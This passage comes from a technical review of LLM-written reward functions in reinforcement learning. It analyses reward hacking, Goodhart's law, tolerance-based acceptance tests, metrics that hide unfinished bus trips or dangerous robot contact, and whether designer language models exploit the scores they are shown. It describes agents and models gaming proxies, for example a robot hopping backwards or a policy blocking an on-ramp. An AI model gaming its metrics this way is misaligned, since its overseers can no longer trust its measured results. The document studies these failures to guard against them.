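The clearest misfire came from two simulated running tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Its cause is in the code, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on a few noisy seeds. These tasks have no finish line. They score a robot on its total reward for moving well, which runs to hundreds or thousands of points per episode. The environment records success as false in every episode.

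The hacking rule flags a mean reward above 0.5 combined with a success rate below 20%, and both conditions held in every probe. The designer model therefore received a diagnosis of reward hacking in each round and responded by removing useful terms from its reward. The 95% stopping threshold was also unreachable, so the revisions could not end early.

The researchers replaced the rules for these tasks with two based on the trend in total reward, or return, during a probe. The loop reports declining returns if the average return in the second half of the probe is less than 90% of the average in the first half, and stagnation if the two averages differ by less than 5%. In a new prompt, the researchers left out the meaningless success rate and told the model to keep bonuses below 10% of a typical episode's return.

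| Task | No added reward | One attempt | Original rules | Return-trend rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,040 | 2,215 |
| Hopper | 453 | 485 | 525 | 472 |

With the new rules, the false alarm disappeared but performance barely changed. They did about as well as a single attempt on HalfCheetah, and on Hopper they scored slightly below the rules they replaced. The return-trend figures come from six seeds and the others from ten, and results varied widely between seeds, so these differences are too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

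Hopper turned out to need more training rather than a better reward. With no added reward, 1,600 episodes of training gave an average return of 882, nearly twice the return from 1,000 episodes. The refinement loop had used those 600 extra episodes on probes and then discarded the policies. Diagnosing the reward could not solve this problem, and none of the rules covers the case where the reward is fine and the training is too short.

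Like a percentage tolerance, the new rules would give wrong results on tasks with negative scores. For example, the loop would report an improvement from −100 to −95 as a decline.

### Tuning the alarm to the task

Fixed cutoffs such as 0.5 only make sense when a success earns a reward of about 1. A detector can instead learn what normal training looks like on each task. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six such detectors and tested them in 15 environments. One learns the usual ratio of training reward to true performance in normal episodes and flags episodes that depart too far from it. Another raises an alarm when the correlation between training reward and true performance falls more than 0.5 below its expected level.

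The detectors' thresholds were set using 2,156 episodes that three experts had labelled. On those episodes, 78.4% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking. That is accurate enough to help decide which runs a person should look at, but less suitable for an automatic loop, where more than one alarm in five would make the designer model try to repair a fault that isn't there.

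A false alarm does less damage if the loop can reject the revision it prompts. In Wang and colleagues' method, that revision becomes the next reward even if the diagnosis was wrong. A tolerance test after each revision could restore the earlier reward if the score fell too far, so a wrong diagnosis would waste a training run but not lose a good reward. The loop would then use the diagnosis only to propose revisions and the acceptance metric to select which ones to keep.

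Neither the hacking rule nor Shihab and colleagues' ratio detector helps if the agent hacks the acceptance metric itself. Both work by finding a gap between the training reward and a separate measure of success, and there is no gap when the agent scores well on both the reward and that measure.

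## When the metric differs from the true objective

A tolerance test can't reveal a fault in the acceptance metric, because it only limits how far a policy's score on that metric may fall. How well this limit protects bus passengers or a robot's owner depends on how closely the metric follows the true objective.

### What a pass guarantees

Let M be the acceptance metric and U the true objective, both on the same scale and both higher when better. With a tolerance of ε, the test accepts a new policy if

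M(new) ≥ M(old) − ε

This bounds the loss in M and puts no limit on the loss in U. Suppose, though, that M and U differ by at most δ for both policies. Then

U(new) ≥ M(new) − δ ≥ M(old) − ε − δ ≥ U(old) − ε − 2δ

so U falls by at most ε + 2δ. The gap counts twice because M may underrate the old policy by δ and overrate the new one by δ. On a bus line where trips average 1,443 seconds, a 10% tolerance is about 144 seconds. If the metric can be wrong by 100 seconds in either direction, an accepted policy could be 344 seconds worse.

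An error that stays the same does no harm. Writing D for M − U, the exact loss is

U(old) − U(new) = [M(old) − M(new)] + [D(new) − D(old)]

and a constant D cancels. The risk comes from new behaviour that the metric misjudges in a new way. Over n acceptances in a row, the tolerances can add up to nε, but the second term stays at 2δ, because the errors of all the policies in between cancel too.

### Why δ is hard to know

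Finding δ requires measuring U, and if U were easy to measure, the loop would use it as the acceptance metric. People may be able to judge U for a few familiar policies, but δ also has to hold for the new policy, whose behaviour nobody has examined yet.

Some researchers assume a fixed limit on the difference between a proxy reward and the true one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that this assumption fails in many realistic cases. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. A policy that blocks the on-ramp raises average speed, because cars on the highway no longer slow down for merging traffic. But commute times keep growing for the cars waiting on the ramp, so the difference between the two rewards can exceed any fixed limit.

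Selection also favours policies whose M overstates U, because M = U + D and choosing a high M tends to choose a high D as well as a high U. Suppose that U and D vary independently across candidates and are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 60 and 30 seconds. A candidate that scores 100 seconds better than average on M is then, on average, only 80 seconds better on U. In the optimizer's curse, luck inflates the selected scores in the same way, but extra test seeds average out luck and do not change D.

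The designer model adds to this pressure because its prompt includes the scores. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a flawed reward as a mixture,

r = α × q + (1 − α) × s

where q is what people really want and s is a spurious feature that happens to earn reward. If α is 0.7, a revision that raises s by 10 points can lower q by 4 points and still raise the score. The paper also constructs a case in which training on such a reward makes the outputs less acceptable to people, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

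### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this collapse, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains them briefly.

The 100-second example is a case of *regressional* Goodhart. The proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on it also selects for error, much as a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will pass over better ones. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, since Bayesian adjustment can correct the estimate. But the adjustment requires some idea of how large the errors are.

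*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. For example, average travel time is a good measure of a bus service only when nearly all passengers reach their stop.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better because they contain more information, but selecting for length can produce answers that are merely long. Evenly spaced buses are a similar proxy for short trips. In the two-line system of Yu and colleagues, the simple feedback rule kept the gaps between buses far more even than the learned controller did, but its passengers' trips averaged 21.5 seconds longer. An acceptance test based on evenness would have ranked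 the worse service higher.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, the agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak for this in 2022 and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. A small network that decides whether to hold a bus cannot reason about the metric, but the language model that writes its reward can, because it receives the scores and a description of what they measure.

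How much harm a proxy can do also depends on how often it is very wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the extreme optimisation of a measure in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful, and they prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. If very large discrepancies are fairly common, the highest scores tend to come from them.

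This theorem concerns a limit that a loop with ten or twenty candidates never approaches, but it is still a reason to worry more about rare, huge errors in a metric than about frequent small ones. A single candidate with a huge error can pass the test and become the new standard.

### Misranked policies

If an agent may choose any policy, almost every imperfect metric is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the metric M and lowers the true objective U. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds even among policies that score within a fixed margin of the best possible, so an acceptance test that discards low-scoring policies does not remove the problem.

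A more hopeful result holds for finite sets of policies, which is closer to the case of a loop that trains only a handful. For any such set containing policies that behave differently, some informative metric ranks the policies differently from U but never reverses U's order. Nobody can pick that metric in advance, because nobody knows which policies the loop will produce. The 14 rewards that GPT-4 wrote for the single bus line give 91 pairs of policies, and the metric must not reverse U's order on any of them.

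A tolerance test can accept a worse policy even when the metric is unhackable. Unhackability rules out a gain in M that comes with a loss in U, but the test also accepts ties and small losses in M. In the house-cleaning example, the proxy that ignores only the kitchen is unhackable. Suppose the old policy cleans the attic and the kitchen, and the new one cleans only the attic. Both score 1 on the proxy, so the new policy passes even with zero tolerance, although it leaves the kitchen dirty. If the test tolerates a loss of one room, a policy that cleans only the attic can replace one that cleans all three rooms.

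Strictly, these theorems apply only to metrics that sum the rewards from each step. Average travel time is total travel time divided by the number of trips, and a policy can change both.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict and note that a hackable metric is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest counting a reversal only when it lowers true reward by more than a set amount. This is closer to what someone running a loop needs to know, but it again requires measuring the true reward, U.

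### Three ways to specify the wrong thing

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, measured how often flawed proxies lead to bad behaviour. They built nine of them for four simulated tasks (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on each proxy, and scored the agents on the true reward. They sorted the flaws into three kinds:

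| Kind of flaw | Example from traffic | Proxies that led to a fall in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right qualities in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological: a different quality standing in for the right one | Average speed instead of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Scope: the right quality over too small an area or period | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

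The cases are few and the researchers chose them, so the counts don't establish which kind is worst. But they show that a flawed proxy often causes no harm.

Four of the five failures appeared suddenly as the researchers gave the agents larger networks. In the merging task with speed as the proxy, agents with small networks learned to slow the other cars slightly so that a car could join the highway. Agents with larger networks learned to stop the joining car on the ramp. This raised average speed, so a test based on speed would have recorded it as an improvement, but it also raised average commute time.

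Checking beforehand that the metric correlates with the objective would not have prevented all of these failures. Pan and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and found hacking even where the two were clearly positively correlated, though not where the correlation was very high.

People may also disagree about which quantity is the true objective. For insulin dosing, Pan and colleagues treat the patient's expected costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, because some patients can't afford the safest treatment. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulator for the same task, but they treat health as the true reward and use a proxy that prioritizes the cost of insulin. A policy can do well under one of these objectives and badly under the other, and a tolerance test can't show which objective is right.

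### From training on a proxy to selecting by one

In most of this research, the agent trains directly on the flawed proxy. In a reward-writing loop, the acceptance metric only determines which policies are kept. A few dozen accept-or-reject decisions optimize the metric much less than a long training run does, so these experiments probably overstate the harm that selection alone would cause.

Optimising a proxy reward can severely reduce the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues consider proxies that correlate positively with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Unrestrained training on the proxy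 led to hacking in all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments. In the traffic simulation, the true reward fell from −2,280 for the base policy to −57,380, about 25 times worse.

The definition fits an acceptance test well, with the last accepted policy as the base. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward that holds for a policy however someone found it, so it carries over to selection. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper version:

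u ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²)

Here u is the new policy's gain in true reward and p is its gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The correlation between the two rewards is r, and χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. χ² is 0 if the policies behave identically, and 1 if the new policy spends all its time on situations and actions that took up half of the base policy's time, in the same relative proportions.

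With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, a candidate that exactly matches the old score (p = 0) could still be 0.44 standard deviations worse on the true objective. To rule out any true loss, the candidate would have to beat the old score by at least 0.44 standard deviations, whereas a tolerance lets it score below the old score.

This bound improves on ε + 2δ because it tightens as the new policy's behaviour gets closer to the old one's. But the loop would need an estimate of r, which takes some measurements of the true reward, and the metric would have to be an average of per-step rewards. The bound also fails if the new policy does something the old one never did. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be in situations the base policy never reaches.

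### Passengers who never arrive

In the published results for the two-line bus system, average travel time is only 3.2% worse without holding buses (1,490 seconds against 1,443). A test with a 10% tolerance would therefore allow a policy that never holds a bus to replace the learned controller.

Yu and colleagues also report that, with no holding, 12.03% of passengers didn't complete their trips within the four simulated hours, compared with 1.07% under the learned controller. They attribute this to long gaps between buses and to buses too full to board. The fixed stopping time can't explain the 11-point difference, because it interrupts some trips under either controller and both serve the same demand.

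The travel-time formula measures the time from when a passenger reaches the stop to when they get off. Passengers still waiting or riding when the simulation ends have no getting-off time, and the paper gives no rule for their trips. The average most likely leaves them out. Counting their time up to the end of the simulation would still understate how long their trips would have taken.

Assuming that the averages cover only finished trips, we can put the missing passengers back. If each unfinished trip counts as x seconds, the two averages become

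no holding: 0.8797 × 1,489.85 + 0.1203 × x

learned controller: 0.9893 × 1,443.13 + 0.0107 × x

With a penalty x of 4,000 seconds for each unfinished trip, no holding is about 22% worse than the learned controller, instead of 3.2%. It fails a 10% test whenever x is above roughly 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes. That seems a modest penalty, since a finished trip takes about 24 minutes on average.

The designer model could not detect the problem because the analyzer's prompt leaves out the share of passengers who finished. The prompt defines only four results for each line: travel time, waiting time, holding time and the variation in gaps.

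As far as the published results show, this omission did no harm. Yu and colleagues' final policy was better than no holding on both travel time and completed trips. Its reward also depends on the gaps between buses and the length of holds, so the agent had no direct incentive to leave passengers behind. The results show only that the test would have accepted a much worse service.

### A thousand passengers

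A constructed example shows how a policy can improve the metric by serving fewer people.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers who finish | 990 | 880 |
| Average time of finished trips | 1,400 s | 1,380 s |
| Passengers who don't finish | 10 | 120 |
| Average if each unfinished trip counts as 4,000 s | 1,426 s | 1,694 s |

The new policy is 20 seconds faster on finished trips, so it passes the acceptance test even with zero tolerance, but it is about 19% worse when unfinished trips are included. The metric understates the old policy's average by 26 seconds and the new policy's by 314 seconds. The difference between these errors accounts for the entire loss.

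The average could have fallen without anyone's trip getting faster. If the 110 additional passengers who don't finish would have taken 1,560 seconds each under the old policy, dropping them from the average alone lowers it from 1,400 to 1,380 seconds. They would tend to be people with long waits or long rides, because those people are the most likely to be still travelling when the simulation ends.

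The 4,000-second figure is arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. The new policy is worse whenever an unfinished trip counts as more than 1,560 seconds, which is less than three minutes longer than the average finished trip under the old policy. Above about 2,850 seconds, the new policy is more than 10% worse.

A loop that used the 1,380-second score as its next comparison score could also reject better policies. The 10% test would then have a limit of 1,518 seconds, so a later candidate that served all 1,000 passengers in an average of 1,530 seconds would fail, even though the new policy's true average is 1,694 seconds.

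### Groups and rare disasters

An average can also hide who gains and who loses. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a metric as a form of compression that gives many different behaviours the same score. They argue that optimisation then moves towards behaviours that get the same score as good ones.

Yu and colleagues tested their controller on six further bus lines in Beijing. It reduced overall average travel time from 915 to 901 seconds, but trips took 1.8% longer on Line 38 and 1.1% longer on Line 55 than they did without holding. If we treat the two sets of 30 tests as independent, both increases are more than three times their standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

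These losses are small, but a 10% tolerance on the overall average allows far larger ones. If trips of average length become three times as long for one passenger in 20, and nothing changes for the others, the overall average rises by exactly 10% and the policy passes.

A test based on average performance can also miss rare disasters. Suppose a policy causes a complete breakdown of service in one morning out of 100. A test of 30 mornings will include no breakdown 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). If none occurs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the breakdown rate is still 9.5%. If one occurs, that morning counts for only a thirtieth of the average, so a breakdown that doubled travel time for the whole morning would raise the average by about 3.3%, well within a 10% tolerance.

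### Short horizons and simulated worlds

The length of the test can change which policy scores best. Holding a bus immediately delays the people on board, while the benefit reaches people at later stops. Yu and colleagues set up controllers that planned holds over 2,000-second periods. Minimising travel time over such a short period would have favoured never holding a bus, so they had these controllers minimise waiting time instead. An acceptance test that ran for only half an hour could also favour never holding a bus, and it would leave a larger share of trips unfinished.

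A four-hour simulation is long enough to show buses bunching together, but not to show how people respond to bad service. It fixes passenger arrivals in advance, so nobody gives up on a slow line and drives to work, and the test can't show whether a policy would lose passengers over a month.

Simulators add an error of their own. If a policy's simulated score differs from its score in the real world by at most δₛ, the bound on the true loss becomes

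ε + 2δ + 2δₛ

In the two-line system, the simulator draws each bus's travel time between stops independently. On a real road, one traffic jam delays several buses in a row, which could affect how well a holding policy works. For the six-line test, Yu and colleagues raised passenger demand above the recorded level to imitate lines busy enough to need holding, so the result is weaker evidence about those lines as they actually run.

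A trained policy may also exploit errors in the simulator. In the Atari game that Pan and colleagues used, the agent flies a plane up a river, and one proxy rewarded it for surviving while firing as little as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, so they earned a high score for survival without flying.

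## What accepted rewards have done in practice

Anyone watching Pan and colleagues' game would have noticed the motionless plane, but the fault did not show in the score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* trained policies on rewards from several methods, scored the policies in the usual way, and then reviewed videos of them.

### One protocol for every method

The 14 reimplemented methods are settings of a single program, so methods that share a step also share its code. The researchers ran six of the 14, plus their own two ERA recipes, on 21 tasks from four suites. Besides Meta-World, they used MuJoCo, which has simple simulated bodies that run, swim, reach or balance. They also used Assistax, in which a robot arm helps a person, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch, and two HumanoidBench tasks, in which a human-shaped robot walks or crawls.

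Every search on a given suite used the same training algorithm. Each search except CARD ran for five rounds of eight candidates and trained 40 policies. CARD writes one reward per round and trained only four policies. It did worse than the others, though by less than one would expect from training a tenth as many policies.

On every suite except Meta-World, most of the methods ranked candidates by total benchmark reward, making it their acceptance metric. RDA and one of the ERA recipes instead used ratings from a vision-language model and had no access to benchmark results during the search. That ERA recipe still came second overall, so a method can reach high benchmark scores without selecting for them.

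### Walking robots that do not walk

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips on two five-point scales. *Completion* measured whether the robot did the task, and *naturalness* measured whether it did so in the way the rater expected. The raters did not know which method had produced each clip.

On HumanoidBench, 9 of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The robots flailed as they moved forward. To check whether the reward was at fault, the researchers wrote two control programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. A tolerance test based on this reward could accept either program as a replacement for one that makes the robot walk properly.

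However, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on these two tasks were the lowest possible. At that rate, nine policies picked without regard to their scores would all look unnatural about two-thirds of the time. The ratings therefore show that a high benchmark reward doesn't guarantee walking, but not that selecting for benchmark reward made the movement stranger. The completion ratings were also very low, so the raters weren't objecting only to style.

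One Assistax policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It did poorly on a separate Assistax reward that represents the patient's preferences. The benchmark reward includes terms for contact force, but it is summed over 1,000 steps, so one dangerous step can have little effect on the total. A metric for the share of steps with safe contact would also fall by only 0.1 percentage points for a single crushing step, far less than any practical tolerance.

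These cases don't show how often accepted policies misbehave, because the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores. Across all the suites, the raters gave 75 clips a high completion score and 11 of those (15%) a low naturalness score.

### When people and scores disagree

The researchers also compared the completion ratings with the benchmark scores of the same clips. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the clips were in the same order whether sorted by people's ratings or by benchmark score.

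| Suite | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60–0.89) |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38–0.72) |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00–0.76) |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04–0.47) |

The researchers take the low correlations as a warning about judging policies from video, since contact force and speed are hard to see. This is consistent with the results in Assistax, where people rated the policies well above their scores. The arm reaches the person and holds a plausible pose, but the camera is often too far away to show whether the tool touches its target.

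On HumanoidBench the difference is reversed, and the raters may well have been right, since a robot that hops backwards isn't walking even if it scores well. The correlation of 0.26 therefore reflects both the limits of video and the faults of the metric, and it is probably also low because so many ratings are at the bottom of the scale.

On HumanoidBench, an acceptance test would need to check the score against what the robot visibly does. But on Assistax, a judge that sees only video could pass an arm that misses the itch or scratches it with dangerous force, so the test would also need the force measurements.

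The human study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. They agreed well on completion (rank correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips that both rated) but less well on naturalness (0.54 on 17 clips). They were highly confident in every naturalness rating on HumanoidBench, but in only 60% of those on Meta-World and 47% on Assistax. A loop that used naturalness as its metric would get a clear signal when a robot flails but a noisy one when an arm moves slightly oddly. The wider comparison is also limited because it covers only robot control and does not systematically vary the designer model.

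### What the 10.4% counts

Yang and colleagues reported reward hacking rates of 10.4% for Eureka and 4.7% for URDP, with the half-open scissors as one example. These rates are hard to use as the missing estimate of how often rewards go wrong, because they describe the cases only as having high reward and low success. They give no cut-off for either, no total number of rewards and no procedure for sorting them. The difference between the two methods could therefore depend partly on the cut-offs they chose, and readers can't work out a margin of error. Both methods used the same designer model, a version of DeepSeek-V3, so a difference in designer model can't explain the gap.

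The definition also covers only policies that hack the training reward, and an acceptance test based on success would reject those. It leaves out policies that hack the success measure, so the 10.4% doesn't measure how many accepted rewards are bad.

A smaller experiment in the same paper examined reward code without training policies on it. The researchers steered a real robot by remote control through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks. They then calculated the average reward for each attempt and compared every success with every failure. If the reward were unrelated to the outcome, the success would score higher in about half the pairs.

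Rewards that a language model wrote without feedback scored the successful attempt above the failed one in 62.5% of pairs for picking up a cube, 47.9% for lifting a pot and 51.3% for opening scissors. With the researchers' own method, which gives the model a map of cause and effect learned from thousands of earlier training runs, all three figures were above 94%. Code that looks sensible can apparently fail to distinguish success from failure, which is a good reason to measure behaviour separately.

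### A model that watches the robot

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both whether a robot reaches the goal and whether it follows its instructions. In their method, RDA, GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks. After training, GPT-5 examines images from each test run, scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains the score. The candidate reward function with the highest average score becomes the basis for the next round.

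In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while keeping contact. A policy trained on one of Eureka's rewards threw the package instead. An early RDA policy succeeded every time by leaning its torso against the package, but a separate model, GPT-4.1, rated how well videos of the policy matched the instruction at only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and rewrote the reward so that pushing the package forward earned points only while both hands touched it. Over the following rounds, the alignment rating rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the benchmark reward. An acceptance test based on success could not have guided this improvement, because the leaning policy already had a perfect score. It would also accept a later reward that led the policy back to leaning.

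Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's alignment rating averaged 0.70 and Eureka's 0.47, although RDA succeeded slightly less often. Their averages were much closer on 12 tabletop tasks, at 0.95 and 0.87. GPT-4.1 produced all of these ratings, and Lee and colleagues did not check them against human ratings. Throwing a package is easy to distinguish from pushing it on video, so the ratings are more believable for this task than they would be for one that depends on force.

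In RDA, GPT-5 judges each candidate using its reward code and the value of each reward component at each step, as well as video. It is instructed to support its scores with those values. In the leaning example, it cited a hand-contact term that reached only 0.14 and then 0.25. The values help with quantities that a camera can't show, but they come from the reward under test. If the code mistakenly counted forearms as hands, GPT-5 would receive misleading contact values along with the images.

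RDA's scores would also be awkward to use with a tolerance. GPT-5 may redefine a subtask after each round, so scores from different rounds may not measure quite the same thing. Averaging can also hide a low score on one subtask. GPT-5 gave the leaning policy 0.5 on hand contact, one of the task's seven subtasks. If the policy had earned full marks on the other six, its average would have been 6.5/7, or about 0.93. With a 10% tolerance, it could then replace a policy that followed the instruction perfectly.

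*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checked judges of this kind by giving Claude Opus 5 twenty evenly spaced frames per run. In a 1,000-step run, that is about one frame every 50 steps, so a brief violent contact can easily fall between frames.

For policies with high benchmark scores, the model's completion ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice its error on weaker policies. The human raters' error stayed near 0.23 at every level. Faulty benchmark scores can't explain the whole difference, because the human ratings were compared with the same scores. The model seems to become less accurate as policies improve, which is when a loop has to distinguish a good reward from a slightly better one. Some of the model's errors occurred because the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only when they looked at the clips themselves.

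### A model that writes its own metric

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025), a language model writes the metric as code. The system, LEARN-Opt, starts from a written description of the robot and the task. One call to the model proposes a measurement, and another turns it into a Python function that scores recorded test runs. LEARN-Opt builds three of these analysers, each of which selects the candidate reward function it rates best, and the final choice is by majority vote.

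A vote doesn't measure how far one candidate is ahead of another, so a tolerance test would need a score from one of the analysers. The test could at least use the same metrics for the whole search, because LEARN-Opt writes them once, at the start.

Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches on each of five tasks with a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. They then repeated the searches with human-defined metrics. The table gives the average result of retraining on the chosen rewards with new seeds.

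| Task and measure | Default reward | Model-written metrics | Human-defined metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

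The average search with model-written metrics did worse than the simulator's default reward on every task. Human-defined metrics clearly improved results on two tasks, the quadcopter and the ant, and made those results much more consistent. On the ant, the standard deviation between searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. This could be because the model usually wrote a reasonable metric but sometimes wrote one that led the search to choose a poor reward.

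Cardenoso and Caarls emphasise the best of the ten searches, which matched or beat Eureka's best on most tasks. But they used the human-defined metrics to identify that search, so someone with only the model's metrics would not know which of the ten rewards to keep. The winner's reported score is also probably somewhat too high, because they used the same four seeds to select it and to score it.

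LEARN-Opt's rewards also tended to do better on the one training seed used in the search than on new seeds. The cabinet drawer was open for 36% of steps on the search seed and 15% on the others. The drop was similar with human-defined metrics, from 38% to 16%, so the way the search selects rewards is a more likely cause than the model's metrics.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

How well a reward works can depend on the training algorithm as well as the seed. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a version of the hungry and thirsty animal task that Singh and colleagues had used. They call a reward *overfitted* if it beats another reward under the algorithm and settings used to tune it, but does worse than that reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

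Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlations between the rankings were 0.04 to 0.12, so a reward's rank under one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank under another.

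Changing the whole algorithm had a similar effect. Across 107 expert-written rewards, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward kept agents free of hunger for about 232,000 of a million steps with DDQN, but for only 107 steps with A2C.

These scores count every step of training, so a reward that leads slowly to a good policy ranks below one that leads there quickly. Rankings based only on the finished policies might agree more. The task is also a single small grid world.

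Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed to solve the task for at least one arrangement of the food and water. Many had rated how good each state was without considering how reward adds up over time. One participant's reward gave the agent 0.3 for every step on which it was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking. Language models make much the same mistake when they write rewards that give the agent too many bonuses.

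The researchers looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. They retrained agents on every reward these participants had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen participants (68%) had discarded a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one algorithm. One of them had discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

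This criterion is fairly easy to meet. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical final choice faced roughly nine comparisons and met the criterion if it lost just one. The 68% probably overstates how often the choice mattered, but some of the losses were too large to dismiss.

An automated loop is likely to have this fault too. It normally trains every candidate with the same algorithm and settings, so its acceptance test can't penalise a reward that would fail with different ones. It should be better at catching the endless drinking, which a metric that counts hunger would expose at once. How much overfitting occurs in practice is still unclear. The RDA and LEARN-Opt studies did not retrain their chosen rewards with a different algorithm, and neither did the study that compared the six published methods with the ERA recipes.

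Overfitting, like a lucky training seed, does no harm to a policy that someone deploys unchanged. It matters if someone reuses the reward or changes the training settings partway through a search. After a settings change, the old comparison score comes from a different experiment, so a fair test would need a new policy trained on the last accepted reward under the new settings.

### Do designer models exploit the metric they are shown?

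A designer model that knows how a loop measures success could, in principle, write rewards that exploit weaknesses in that measurement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* predicts, as a hypothesis, that stronger methods will widen the gap between scores and natural behaviour for this sort of reason. These studies contain little direct evidence for it. The strange gaits on HumanoidBench don't settle the question, because a training algorithm can find a strange gait even when the designer wasn't trying to exploit the measurement.

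A direct test would run the same searches with the metric visible and hidden, and have people rate the resulting behaviour. Two of the 30 design choices in the comparison come close. One adds the numerical score to the designer model's feedback, and the other disguises the metric's name. Neither clearly improved benchmark scores, but benchmark scores alone can't distinguish exploitation from real improvement, so this is weak evidence either way.

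The researchers also measured whether rewards grew more like the hidden benchmark reward during a search, as they might if the designer model were inferring it from the scores. They used a measure called EPIC, which first removes differences that cannot change the best policy. It then compares the two rewards over a sample of steps:

distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Here ρ is the correlation between the two rewards. Rewards that favour the same policies have a distance of 0, and unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.7.

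On Meta-World, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD had a distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark reward, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Random rewards averaged 0.65. The rewards were this close from the first round, possibly because the benchmarks are public and the designer model had already learned about them. Five rounds of revision did not bring them closer. Among 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. On MuJoCo, the rewards from Eureka and RDA moved slightly away from the benchmark reward, and only CARD's moved closer.

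Eureka's designer model receives benchmark results and RDA's does not, yet the distances between their rewards and the benchmark reward changed in much the same way. Resemblance to the benchmark reward didn't predict good scores, with correlations of −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward to train on need not match the objective. These results are evidence against one form of exploitation, in which the designer model reconstructs the benchmark reward. They can't rule out other forms, because the sampled steps come from competent policies, and two rewards that agree on those steps may still differ in the unusual situations where hacking happens.

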